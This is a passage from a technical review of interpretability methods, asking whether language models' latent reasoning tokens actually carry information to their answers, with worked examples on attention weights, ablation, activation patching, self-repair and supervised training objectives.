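*MUX* concludes that its method uses latent reasoning better than CODI does when producing the answer. The difference between the two models is consistent across problems, but all four lifts are below 1, so both models gave the latent tokens less than a uniform share of attention. With six latent tokens and about 67 visible tokens, the uniform share is about 9%, so the lifts at the colon correspond to roughly 5% of the attention for *MUX* and 3% for CODI.

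An attention sink lowers the lift of every other token, so a lift below 1 does not show that a model neglects its latent tokens. If the first token takes 60% of the attention and the rest is divided equally, the latent tokens have a lift of about 0.4. For the same reason, a higher lift may only reflect a weaker sink. With sinks of 46% and 71% and equal attention to everything else, the lifts would be close to the 0.544 and 0.295 that *MUX* measured. Dividing by a uniform share of the attention outside the sink, instead of a uniform share of the total, would test this.

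A more basic problem is that the average over all five positions includes attention that cannot affect the answer. In the last layer, what the position of "is" reads from the latent tokens affects only the prediction of the next token, which is always a colon. There is no later layer in which the answer position could collect that information. Only the figures for the final colon concern the answer, and they do not show whether information reached the colon in earlier layers, either directly or through the words "The answer is".

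Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, make a similar argument about a model that mixes latent tokens with written text. During training, their method inserts latent tokens where the model is unsure of the next word, and builds each one by combining a hidden state with an average of the embeddings of likely words. Using 100 samples, they averaged Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer attention over heads and compared the result with that of a version that used pause tokens, which carry no computed content. The latent tokens received substantially more attention than the pause tokens, and Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model actively uses the information in the latent tokens.

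Averaging over the heads of the last layer has all the problems described above, and the two versions differed in training. More attention also does not always mean more useful content. In the visual reasoning model mentioned at the start, attention to the latent positions rose when the vectors there were all zeros.

The same paper contains better evidence. When Liu and colleagues made the trained models ignore their latent tokens at test time, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks fell from 52.4% to 43.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 68.8% to 62.3% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model lost 17.2 points on one benchmark but gained 1.7 on another, a difference that the last-layer attention weights would not have predicted. Part of the loss may come from running the models without tokens they always had in training.

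### Predicting the effect of removing a token

Attention weights can be good evidence if researchers first calibrate them against interventions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces a method called AT2, which learns how far to trust each head. The researchers remove random subsets of tokens from a set of training examples and measure how much the model's output changes. They then fit one coefficient $\theta_h$ per head, so that the estimated influence of token $j$ is

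$$\hat\tau_j = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,j},$$

where $a_{h,j}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to token $j$ while the model generates its output. For a new output, the method needs no further removals, because the model has already computed the weights.

AT2 was about as reliable as methods that remove tokens separately for every new example, and several times more efficient. It also worked in cases where averaging attention weights over heads and layers was quite inaccurate. Using AT2 to delete unimportant passages from the context in HotpotQA improved answer quality.

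The fitted coefficients help explain why AT2 does better than an average. A head that puts most of its attention on a sink, or whose output has little effect on later layers, can receive a coefficient near zero. The method can also credit tokens whose influence passes through relays, because removing a token from the input removes its effect on every route. But each head has the same coefficient for all tokens, so the method cannot correct for one token whose value vector is small. It also estimates how much a token matters without showing which route its information took.

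*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to models that reason about images. For each pair of generated text span and image region, it averages the attention within every head and uses the averages as features, so a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer gives 1,152 features per pair. An estimator uses these features to predict how the output would change if the model could not attend to that region. The researchers trained the estimator only on examples that the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable when the model is wrong.

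### What the weights establish on their own

Without value vectors or interventions, attention weights support fairly narrow claims. A weight of exactly zero rules out a direct link between two positions in that head, but softmax produces exact zeros only where the architecture blocks attention, as it does for later tokens in a text-generating model. A small positive weight rules out much less. A set of tokens with total attention weight $A$ can add a vector of length at most $A \max_i \lVert v_i\rVert$ to the head's output, where $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, and that maximum cannot be determined from the weights.

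Two networks can have different attention weights even when their answers depend on the same tokens. One network may give a token twice the weight but halve its value vector, which leaves the token's contribution unchanged. Similar weights do not show that the routes are the same, because the value vectors may carry different information.

Weights are better evidence of how a head selects tokens across many inputs. Bibal and colleagues describe studies of BERT and GPT-2 in which particular heads attended to the direct objects of verbs, to the nouns that go with articles, or to specific parts of speech. These patterns describe a head's general behavior but do not explain any single prediction. The Gemma head's weights show that it switches from the first token to the apostrophe when an apostrophe comes before the current token. The lengths of the value vectors are needed to see that the head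 also adds much more to the residual stream in that case.

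## Do interventions settle which route was used?

In an intervention, an investigator changes something inside a running network and observes the effect on the answer. This can show that a route mattered on the inputs tested, or that a route can carry the answer. It rarely shows that a route was the only one used, because another may carry the same information or take over once the investigator cuts the first. Some interventions also produce effects that never occur in the untouched network.

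### What each intervention changes

At a given position, a head's output is $\alpha V = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $\alpha$ is the list of attention weights and the rows of $V$ are the value vectors. Attention knockout changes only $\alpha$. The investigator sets the scores of chosen source tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so those tokens get zero weight and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. With weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), blocking the first token gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). If the answer gets worse, the head's direct link to that token was probably necessary on this input with the other links in place. If nothing changes, the token's information may still have arrived through another head or in two hops through an intermediate position.

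Ablation usually replaces the head's whole output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over a dataset (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resample ablation). *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a gentler version that keeps the value vectors and gives every visible token the same attention weight, so the head can still read the tokens but no longer selects among them.

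Pattern patching copies only a head's attention weights from a first run into a second, which makes the head's output $\alpha_1 V_2$ and tests the effect of where the head attends. Output patching copies the whole product, $\alpha_1 V_1$, and tests the effect of the head's output.

| Intervention | Head's output becomes | What stays fixed | Claim that a large effect supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | $\alpha V$ with some weights at 0 and the rest rescaled | The value vectors | This link was necessary here |
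| Ablation | Zeros, an average, or the output on another input | Everything computed before the head | This head was necessary here |
| Pattern patching | $\alpha_1 V_2$ | The second run's value vectors | This choice of tokens is sufficient to redirect the answer |
| Output patching | $\alpha_1 V_1$ | The rest of the second run's state at that point | This output carries the first run's content |

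Pattern patching can distinguish attention weights that produce the same head output. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 1 on the values 0, 1 and 2, so output patching treats them alike. Patching these weights into a second run with values 0, 0 and 4 gives 1 and 1.6.

### Rerouting attention in a looped transformer

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, used both kinds of patch on looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly. They trained small models on graph walks, in which every node has one successor and the model must name the node eight steps from the start. The models in the patching tests had two layers, repeated six times. The researchers then froze these layers and trained a linear map that adjusts the hidden states between loops. With one such map, an extra loop moved the answer one step further, and with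 another, two steps.

The comparison of patches uses pairs of runs on different graphs. In the first run, the walk has reached node C, which leads to D. In the second run, the walk has reached A. In that graph, A leads to B and C leads to E. If attention patterns determine which record the model looks up, patching the first run's pattern into the second should make the head look at C and read E. Patching the head's output instead should bring in D from the first run.

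Pattern patches produced E in 77.8% of cases, and output patches produced D in 80.9%. The experimenters repeated the test on Ouro, a looped language model, using sentences about people passing a letter along. The task was to identify who ended up with the letter. The corresponding figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

The answer E is strong evidence because neither run produces it without the patch. If the patch had only carried over the first run's answer or its general context, the model would have output D.

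Wu and colleagues also swapped attention patterns between two runs on the same input, one with the linear map and one without. In the small models, the steered pattern raised next-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6% in the run without the map, and the unsteered pattern lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1% in the run with the map. The pattern therefore accounts for part of the effect, and the rest comes from elsewhere in the hidden state. In Ouro, the pattern accounted for nearly all of the effect. Steered patterns gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 for full steering, and the reverse patch gave none. Patching in only the values, patterns from the wrong loop, or patterns from an unrelated graph also gave none.

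Finally, they exchanged patterns between a run steered to move one step and a run steered to move two. The one-step run then gave the two-step answer in 65.9% of cases, up from 0.1%, and the two-step run gave the one-step answer in 78.5%, up from 0.5%.

The experimenters chose these three small models because their intermediate readouts advanced sometimes by one step and sometimes by two, so the models may not be representative. The tests also rely on steered states. They show that attention patterns can switch what the frozen layers do, but not that the patterns do so without steering.

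### Two routes that each suffice

Suppose an answer position can receive a 1 by two routes. Route P runs through a latent token, and route Q runs directly from the question. Let $r_P$ and $r_Q$ be 1 when the corresponding route is open and 0 when an investigator cuts it. One network computes $\min(1, r_P + r_Q)$, so either route is enough. Another computes $\max(0, r_P + r_Q - 1)$, so both routes are necessary.

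| Routes open | Output if either suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 |
| P only | 1 | 0 |
| Q only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Cutting one route at a time in the intact first network has no effect, so an investigator would conclude that neither route matters, even though cutting both changes the network's output. If the investigator instead starts with both routes cut and restores one at a time, restoring either route repairs the first network, but neither restoration repairs the second. Removal tests whether a route is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, so the two tests can correctly give different results for the same route.

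All four rows together do not settle which route was used. A third network could read P and use Q only if P is missing. Its outputs would match the first network's in every row, but when it is intact, all the information would come through P. Telling the two apart requires checking inside the intact run whether Q contributes to the answer position's state.

### When later layers compensate

Language models contain redundancy of this kind. In the standard indirect object identification test, a model reads a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 Small identified three heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the last position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28,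 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

They also prove that measurements on the intact network can miss a backup. A head that does nothing until the name movers fail can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a head that never does anything. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.941 at finding the known backups, against 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the score to about 0.40. The ranking is therefore specific to the heads removed, and the investigator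 has to know the first route before the method can find its backup.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They distinguished a layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's score while everything else stays the same, from its total effect, which includes the reactions of all later layers. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it.

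One experiment on 1,209 factual prompts replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so an ordinary ablation there would greatly understate what the layer contributed. Dropout, the random removal of units during training, cannot explain the effect because the model was trained without it.

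Some of the compensation is a by-product of normalization. The network rescales the final hidden state before it scores the vocabulary, so removing one contribution can change the scale of all the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed that this rescaling repairs part of the damage from removing single heads. It also found the amount of repair too noisy to summarize in a single statistic.

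Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject the idea that other components step in at all. They argue that the compensating components oppose the removed one all the time, and that ablation merely releases the opposition. They tested this on true and false statements. For each pair of statements, they set a key neuron to values between the one it has on the true statement and the one it has on the false statement. They measured the intervention by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the neuron has its partner's value. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed a straight line,

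$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

If $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and 1 after a full swap. An ablation study would make this component look like a backup, although its rule never changed. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal was weak enough and then rise. In four language models, 68 of the 81 components tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well.

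This dispute matters for routing because a backup head is a second route to the answer, while a released counterweight need not carry any of the missing information. The evidence for the counterweight account comes mostly from one true-or-false task. On GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights, and three did not. Both kinds of reaction can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time from a small Pythia model, the backup heads' response grew while the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero.

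### Activations outside the normal range

An ablation is easiest to interpret if the replacement value means "no signal", and zero often doesn't. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The neutral value is the midpoint, 4. In Ahmad and colleagues' units, setting the neuron to $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. For the true statement, $\Delta = -2$, so a zero gives a dose of −4, far beyond a full swap. For the false statement, $\Delta = 2$ and the dose is 4. Zeroing the neuron there makes the original signal four times as strong, when the point was to remove it.

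Mean ablation is neutral on average, but not for every pair. When a pair's two values are close together, $\Delta$ is small, so a mean even slightly off their midpoint is a large dose. The heavy noise that Cui and colleagues added to latent tokens pushed them much further outside the normal range.

### Patches that credit an unused route

Patching can also make it look as if the network uses a route that it does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

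Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ changes only the first two units. With a run on $x = 3$ and a source run on 5, the hidden units become (4, 1, 3), and the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 3 = 5$. The patch transfers the source run's answer through units that the network does not use, because the first unit differs between the runs and the patch converts that difference into activity in the second. Patching either unit alone or setting both to zero leaves the output unchanged, so a test of necessity would have exposed the mistake.

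Makelov and colleagues concede that in so small a network the roles depend on the choice of coordinates, and that a rotation would make the misleading direction the genuine one. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, and they found the same misleading effect there. On GPT-2 Small's name task, they trained a direction in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute very little. Patching the whole block slightly reversed the intended effect on the correct name's lead, scoring −8% on a scale where positive numbers mean a successful patch. Patching only the learned direction scored 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero, the score dropped to 13.5%. The matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such patches.

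The same check supported a direction they had trained in the residual stream, which scored 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of a state can have more effect than patching all of it. If one splits a state into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, the effects sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the entire state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the answer in the opposite direction. In one model judging film reviews, a single learned direction in the last hidden state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state, so the other directions together must cancel about two thirds of that movement.

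The size of the effect depended largely on the training objective, because a method that rewards larger effects finds directions with larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, the effect-seeking directions appeared to work even at some sites where patching the whole state had no significant effect, mostly by changing where later heads attended. A learned patch can thus create the routing it seems to reveal. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing any learned patch with replacing the entire state, which involves no training.

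### Moving a head's state to another prompt

Suppose removing a head harms the behaviour, its activation contains the relevant information, and restoring the activation repairs the harm. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether such a head holds the requested computation. The test moved head activations to prompts that ask for a different computation. If a head's state means "add", then patching it into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

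The study used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations. It included three controls: a patch from a prompt with the same computation but different wording, a patch from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation, and a random change of matching size.

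In Qwen, one of the three models, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on the clock-time task and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Moving that head's state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but the control with the same computation raised it by 1.338. The patch had therefore moved the prompt's general context and not the instruction to add.

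In Quirke's table of representative cases, eight heads or sets of heads repaired the damage at the prompt's tokens, but none carried its computation into another prompt. Their effects on the other prompt were negligible, in the wrong direction or no larger than the controls. In a further test on two-step sums, Qwen never gave the source prompt's answer in 32 attempts for either direction of the swap.

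A null result of this kind is informative only to the extent that the test can detect a state that does transfer. The method did detect one in Qwen when the prompt left the task open, as adding a known task vector raised success from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly named another task. In a small transformer trained on modular sums, the method could override an instruction for only one of three random seeds. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the models lack such states, since other components or groups of heads might hold them.

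Wu and colleagues' pattern patches did redirect the computation, possibly because their paired runs had aligned token positions. An attention pattern copied from one run therefore still pointed to the corresponding record in the other. A head's output is not tied to positions in this way, and it mixes the content of everything the head has read.

### How many explanations survive

The examples so far involve one or two rival routes. Méloux and colleagues counted every rival they could enumerate in the exclusive-or network described at the start, and found four kinds of ambiguity.

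An investigator can start by finding a sub-network that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its units compute. Neither step gave a unique answer, because 85 sub-networks had perfect accuracy and each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, in which the units act as different combinations of logic gates. This gives 45,543 explanations in total.

The other two arise when the investigator starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for it in the network. The test is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for exclusive-or, and both scored 100%. They also found 159 ways to locate the algorithms' steps in the network's units, all with perfect scores. A perfect score on this test therefore does not identify the algorithm or where it runs.

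When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of surviving explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted sub-network. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

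These networks are tiny and have no attention, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid sub-networks in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in language models should explain why it would.

### When the translation is too flexible

Comparing an algorithm with a network requires a map from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer's hidden state determines the input, that every layer has, for each output, a hidden state that leads to it, and that the network has enough units to mirror the order of the algorithm's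 steps.

The test is uninformative if hidden states determine the input, a property called injectivity that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models. A complicated enough map can then calculate any variable of any algorithm from a hidden state. To simulate an intervention, the map only needs to write a state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

In language models with random weights, which cannot do the name task, trained non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves it. They also reached high accuracy in small trained models that had never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, so restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test informative again. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the information linearly, which no intervention has verified.

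The proof shows only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues note that the proof requires perfect knowledge of the network and amounts to extreme overfitting, and that it does not guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Whole-state patches and pattern patches avoid this problem because they copy states without a learned translation.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

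Méloux and colleagues consider the view that which route was used may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a network, because several incompatible explanations may serve equally well. They cite a 2024 response to Makelov and colleagues that takes this view on the grounds that a learned direction still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model, whatever route the patch activates.

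That reply is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the model's latent tokens supplied its answer, because two explanations that predict behaviour equally well may disagree about that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many failures in the field to this kind of ambiguity and proposes that methods show all the equivalent explanations instead of reporting an arbitrary one. If every surviving explanation sends an intermediate result through the latent tokens, that part of the route is identified even if no single explanation is. In the network with two sufficient routes, the surviving explanations disagree about P, and only a further observation can decide between them.

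### From average effects to a single answer

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim is that an activation predicts a behaviour. An interventional claim is that changing the activation changes the behaviour over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what the model would have done on one particular prompt if the activation had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. For example, showing that adding a vector makes a model refuse harmful requests under the tested conditions doesn't establish that the vector is the model's own mechanism for refusing, or that it will work on new kinds of attack.

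Averaging an intervention's effect over prompts can hide the route used on each one. If cutting a link lowers the right answer's lead by 2 on half the prompts and raises it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the link affects the lead on every prompt.

Unlike a patient in a medical trial, a network can process the same prompt again with one activation changed. McGrath and colleagues similarly point out that an investigator knows a network's causal structure completely and can intervene as often as desired. A counterfactual about a specified activation is therefore easy to check, so Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision may seem too pessimistic for neural networks.

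Interventions are hard to interpret when a question doesn't specify which activation to use. "Would the model have got this right without its latent reasoning?" could mean deleting the latent tokens, setting them to zero or swapping in those from another question, and these changes can give different results. For example, Aswal and colleagues' deletion and patching tests on Llama with Coconut gave opposite impressions of how much the latent tokens mattered. Each result correctly answers a different counterfactual question, and the investigator has to decide which question was intended.

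## Which training objectives and designs constrain the route?

Developers can constrain the route while they build the model, either by adding a term to the loss or by removing connections. Training each latent token to represent a step of written reasoning constrains what the tokens contain, but it does not make the answer depend on them. Training a model to respond correctly when some of its internal states come from another input constrains how much those states influence the answer. Removing a connection rules out that direct link, but the information may still arrive through other connections.

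### A target for each latent token

*MUX* gives each latent token its own piece of the teacher's written solution as a target. For a latent token that stands for the step "5+3=8", the target is a probability distribution that divides all its weight among the five tokens of that step. If $r_i^1, r_i^2, \dots$ are the tokens of step $i$, the target is

$$\text{mux}(r_i) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\text{onehot}(r_i^j),$$

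where "onehot" is a vector with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and the positive weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1. The model's output matrix and a softmax turn the latent token $x_i$ into a distribution $f(x_i)$ over the same vocabulary. The step-level loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of these distributions from their targets. The latent token itself remains a continuous vector, and the model needs the projection onto words only during training.

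With equal weights, "3+3" and "33+" would have the same target, with two thirds on "3" and one third on "+". *MUX* therefore uses unequal weights, for example making each one 0.9 times the one before. The token "3" then gets 0.668 of the weight in "3+3" and 0.701 in "33+". The paper proves that a target determines the order of its tokens if and only if no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. A factor of 0.9 satisfies this condition for any step length in exact arithmetic, and for steps of up to 11 tokens in 32-bit arithmetic.

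The step-level loss puts the steps into the latent tokens. With Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, the five likeliest words for a latent token included 68.6% of the tokens in the corresponding step, compared with 12.5% for CODI. Removing endpoint matching barely changed this figure (68.1%) but lowered accuracy from about 57% to 48.7%. The step-level loss thus determines what one can read from the latent tokens, while endpoint matching helps the model answer correctly.

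*MUX* also proves that when the targets differ and the loss is small enough, the latent tokens cannot all be nearly the same vector. The paper counts this as preventing shortcuts, because identical tokens cannot carry the steps of a solution. But an answer position might not use the tokens even when they are all different.

### A lower bound on attention to the latent tokens

Proposition 16 of *MUX* links the step-level loss to attention. Let $s_i(p)$ be the score, before the softmax, that the answer position gives latent token $i$ when the token's decoded content is $p$. The bound depends on two quantities:

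- The margin $\Delta$ is the smallest amount by which the score of any latent token would exceed the score of any background position if every latent token matched its target exactly.
- The drift $\omega(\delta)$ is the largest drop in a latent token's score that can result from replacing its target with some distribution within a divergence of $\delta$.

If $|\mathcal{K}|$ latent tokens have targets and $n$ of them lie within $\delta$ of those targets, then

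$$n \ge |\mathcal{K}|\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}}{\delta}\right), \qquad A \ge \frac{n\,e^{\Delta - \omega(\delta)}}{n\,e^{\Delta - \omega(\delta)} + |\mathcal{B}|},$$

where $A$ is the attention mass on the latent tokens and $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of background positions. The first inequality holds because the loss is an average, so only a few tokens can be far from their targets when it is small. For the second, each of the $n$ close tokens has a score at least $\Delta - \omega$ above the highest background score. Its term in the softmax is therefore at least $e^{\Delta-\omega}$ times the largest background term, and there are $|\mathcal{B}|$ background terms in all.

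Suppose there are six latent tokens and 61 background positions, as in a typical GSM8K problem. If the loss is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.3, at least four tokens are close to their targets. The latent tokens then receive at least 33% of the attention if $\Delta - \omega = 2$, at least 6% if it is 0, and at least 0.9% if it is $-2$. The guarantee is useful only if the answer position already gives the targets higher attention scores than the background and the drift does not cancel that difference.

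The step-level loss does not create the preference. The construction in Proposition 17, which matches the endpoint with almost no attention to the latent tokens, changes only the attention weights at the answer position. That position comes after the latent tokens, so the tokens and their loss do not change. A network can therefore have zero step-level loss, match the endpoint and still give its latent tokens almost no attention, if the background can supply the endpoint. Such a network has a large negative margin in the sense of Proposition 16. The two propositions reach opposite conclusions largely because the attention scores are given in Proposition 16, while the weights can be set freely in Proposition 17.

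Drift can also be large when the loss is small. Suppose a word is absent from a step, and a latent token's probability for that word falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The divergence changes by only about 0.001, but the word's score before the softmax falls by about 14 relative to other words' scores. The latent vector must change to produce this drop, and its key may change too.

*MUX* measures neither the margin nor the drift. It derives a margin from the teacher, reasoning that if the answer position scores the written steps above the background, and scores each latent target about as highly as the step it replaces, then it also scores the latent targets above the background. It cites earlier studies for the first condition but measures neither condition in its own models. It does report last-layer attention, where the latent tokens received less than a uniform share. If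 all six tokens had outranked every background position, their share would have been above uniform. An attention sink in the background is enough to prevent this, because the margin compares each latent token with the highest-scoring background position.

Even a large attention mass would not show that the answer uses the latent tokens, because the weights leave out the value vectors.

### Decoded steps, averaged states and cached keys

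SIM-CoT, CoLaR and KaVa also supervise individual latent tokens, but with different targets. SIM-CoT's decoder is as large as the main model, and *MUX* estimates that it adds a training overhead of 16% on short solutions and 32% on longer ones. CoLaR's averaged targets need no decoder.

*MUX* reports an experiment suggesting that a decodable latent token may contribute little to the answer. Llama 3.2 1B solved 31.6% of GSM8K problems when trained with SIM-CoT's decoding loss but no endpoint matching, barely more than the 30.9% solved by a model that answers directly. Under the same conditions, training with the loss in *MUX* gave 48.7%. Whether a latent token contains a reasoning step is therefore a separate question from whether the model can use it.

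KaVa's training target constrains routing most directly. It trains the latent tokens to reproduce, layer by layer, keys and values that the teacher computed for its written reasoning. Later positions can read earlier ones only through their keys and values. If a model served as its own teacher and its latent tokens reproduced all the keys and values exactly, everything after the reasoning would proceed as in the teacher, with the same attention weights in every head. But KaVa keeps only the keys and values that it scores as important, so fewer tokens share the attention and the weights cannot all be the same. An exact match would also copy any shortcut that the teacher takes.

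### Does stronger supervision narrow the alternatives?

Cui and colleagues conclude that step-level supervision reduces shortcuts but limits how many possible solutions a latent token can hold. They sampled 100 answers from each model for every GSM8K problem, and the table gives the average number of different answers per problem.

| Method | Target for each latent token? | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
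|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, modified | No | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | No | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | Yes | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | Yes | 3.2 | 7.6 |

Only CoLaR on GPT-2 clearly shows a loss of answer variety. SIM-CoT gave slightly more varied answers than CODI on both models, and on Llama CoLaR gave more varied answers than either. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's shortcuts push it toward a single answer, which would hide the loss. Answer variety is also an indirect measure, because a model may give varied answers when it is unsure.

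More variety did not make the answers more reliable. With the modified Coconut on GPT-2, at least one of the 100 answers was right for 69% of problems, but the most frequent answer was right for only 39%.

The drawback may depend on what the target contains. For search problems, *MUX* analyses targets that give equal weight to every option open at each step. One of its test tasks is to put a plus or minus sign before each of four digits so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. After the digits 3 and 5, the possible totals are 8, 2, −2 and −8. In a small model trained with *MUX*, the five most likely words for a latent token covered 90.4% of the totals reachable at that step, compared with 13.6% for Coconut. Accuracy was 99.6% with *MUX* and 92.8% with Coconut.

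### Changing the training examples

On the ProsQA logic puzzles, Cui and colleagues also made Coconut depend on its latent tokens without giving those tokens any target, by changing its training in two ways. They mixed examples from earlier stages into later ones, so that the model kept training with fewer latent tokens and more written steps. In the early stages, they trained the model to predict only the next step after the latent tokens, instead of all the remaining steps and the answer. This avoids repeatedly rewarding the model for going directly from the question to the answer.

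| Training on ProsQA | Accuracy | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original Coconut | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| With examples from earlier stages | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| With next-step prediction only | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| With both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

The original model withstood the same noise, so the noise does not disrupt every network, and the model with both changes must draw on the latent positions. But its 4.4% accuracy is far below guessing, so it mostly stopped giving valid answers. The result does not show that the latent tokens contained the chain of categories leading to the answer. Swapping latent tokens between two puzzles would test that.

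This result comes from one model on one dataset, and the original route stays open because the answer position can still attend to the question. Changing the data alone did not stop the model from using that route, which agrees with Aswal and colleagues' finding that a Coconut model trained on mixed stages lost little accuracy on ProsQA without its latent tokens.

### Agreement under the same internal swap

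Endpoint matching compares two models only on ordinary runs. Interchange intervention training also compares them when some internal states come from a run on a different input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced the method for training a network to follow a program. The developers choose a variable $V$ in the program $C$ and assign it to a set of units $\Pi(V)$ in the network $N$. They then pick a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and minimize

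$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{Swap}(C, b, s, V),\ \text{Swap}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big),$$

where $\text{Swap}(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of $M$ on $b$ when $V$ has the value it would take on $s$. The program supplies the correct answer for the swapped run.

A network for the logical "and" of two inputs shows what ordinary tests miss. The inputs $p$ and $q$ are 0 or 1, and the program has one variable for each. The network has two units,

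$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q,$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. Now take the base input $p = 0, q = 1$ and replace $h_1$ with its value on the source input $p = 1, q = 0$. The program combines $p = 1$ from the source with $q = 1$ from the base and gives "true". The network computes $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$ and gives "false", because part of the evidence for each input travels through the other unit.

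The network gets 26 of the 32 possible swaps right (81.25%). After one training step on a single swap, it gets all 32 right. The cross-connections of 0.05 remain but are now too small to change any answer, so perfect accuracy on swaps limits leakage without eliminating it.

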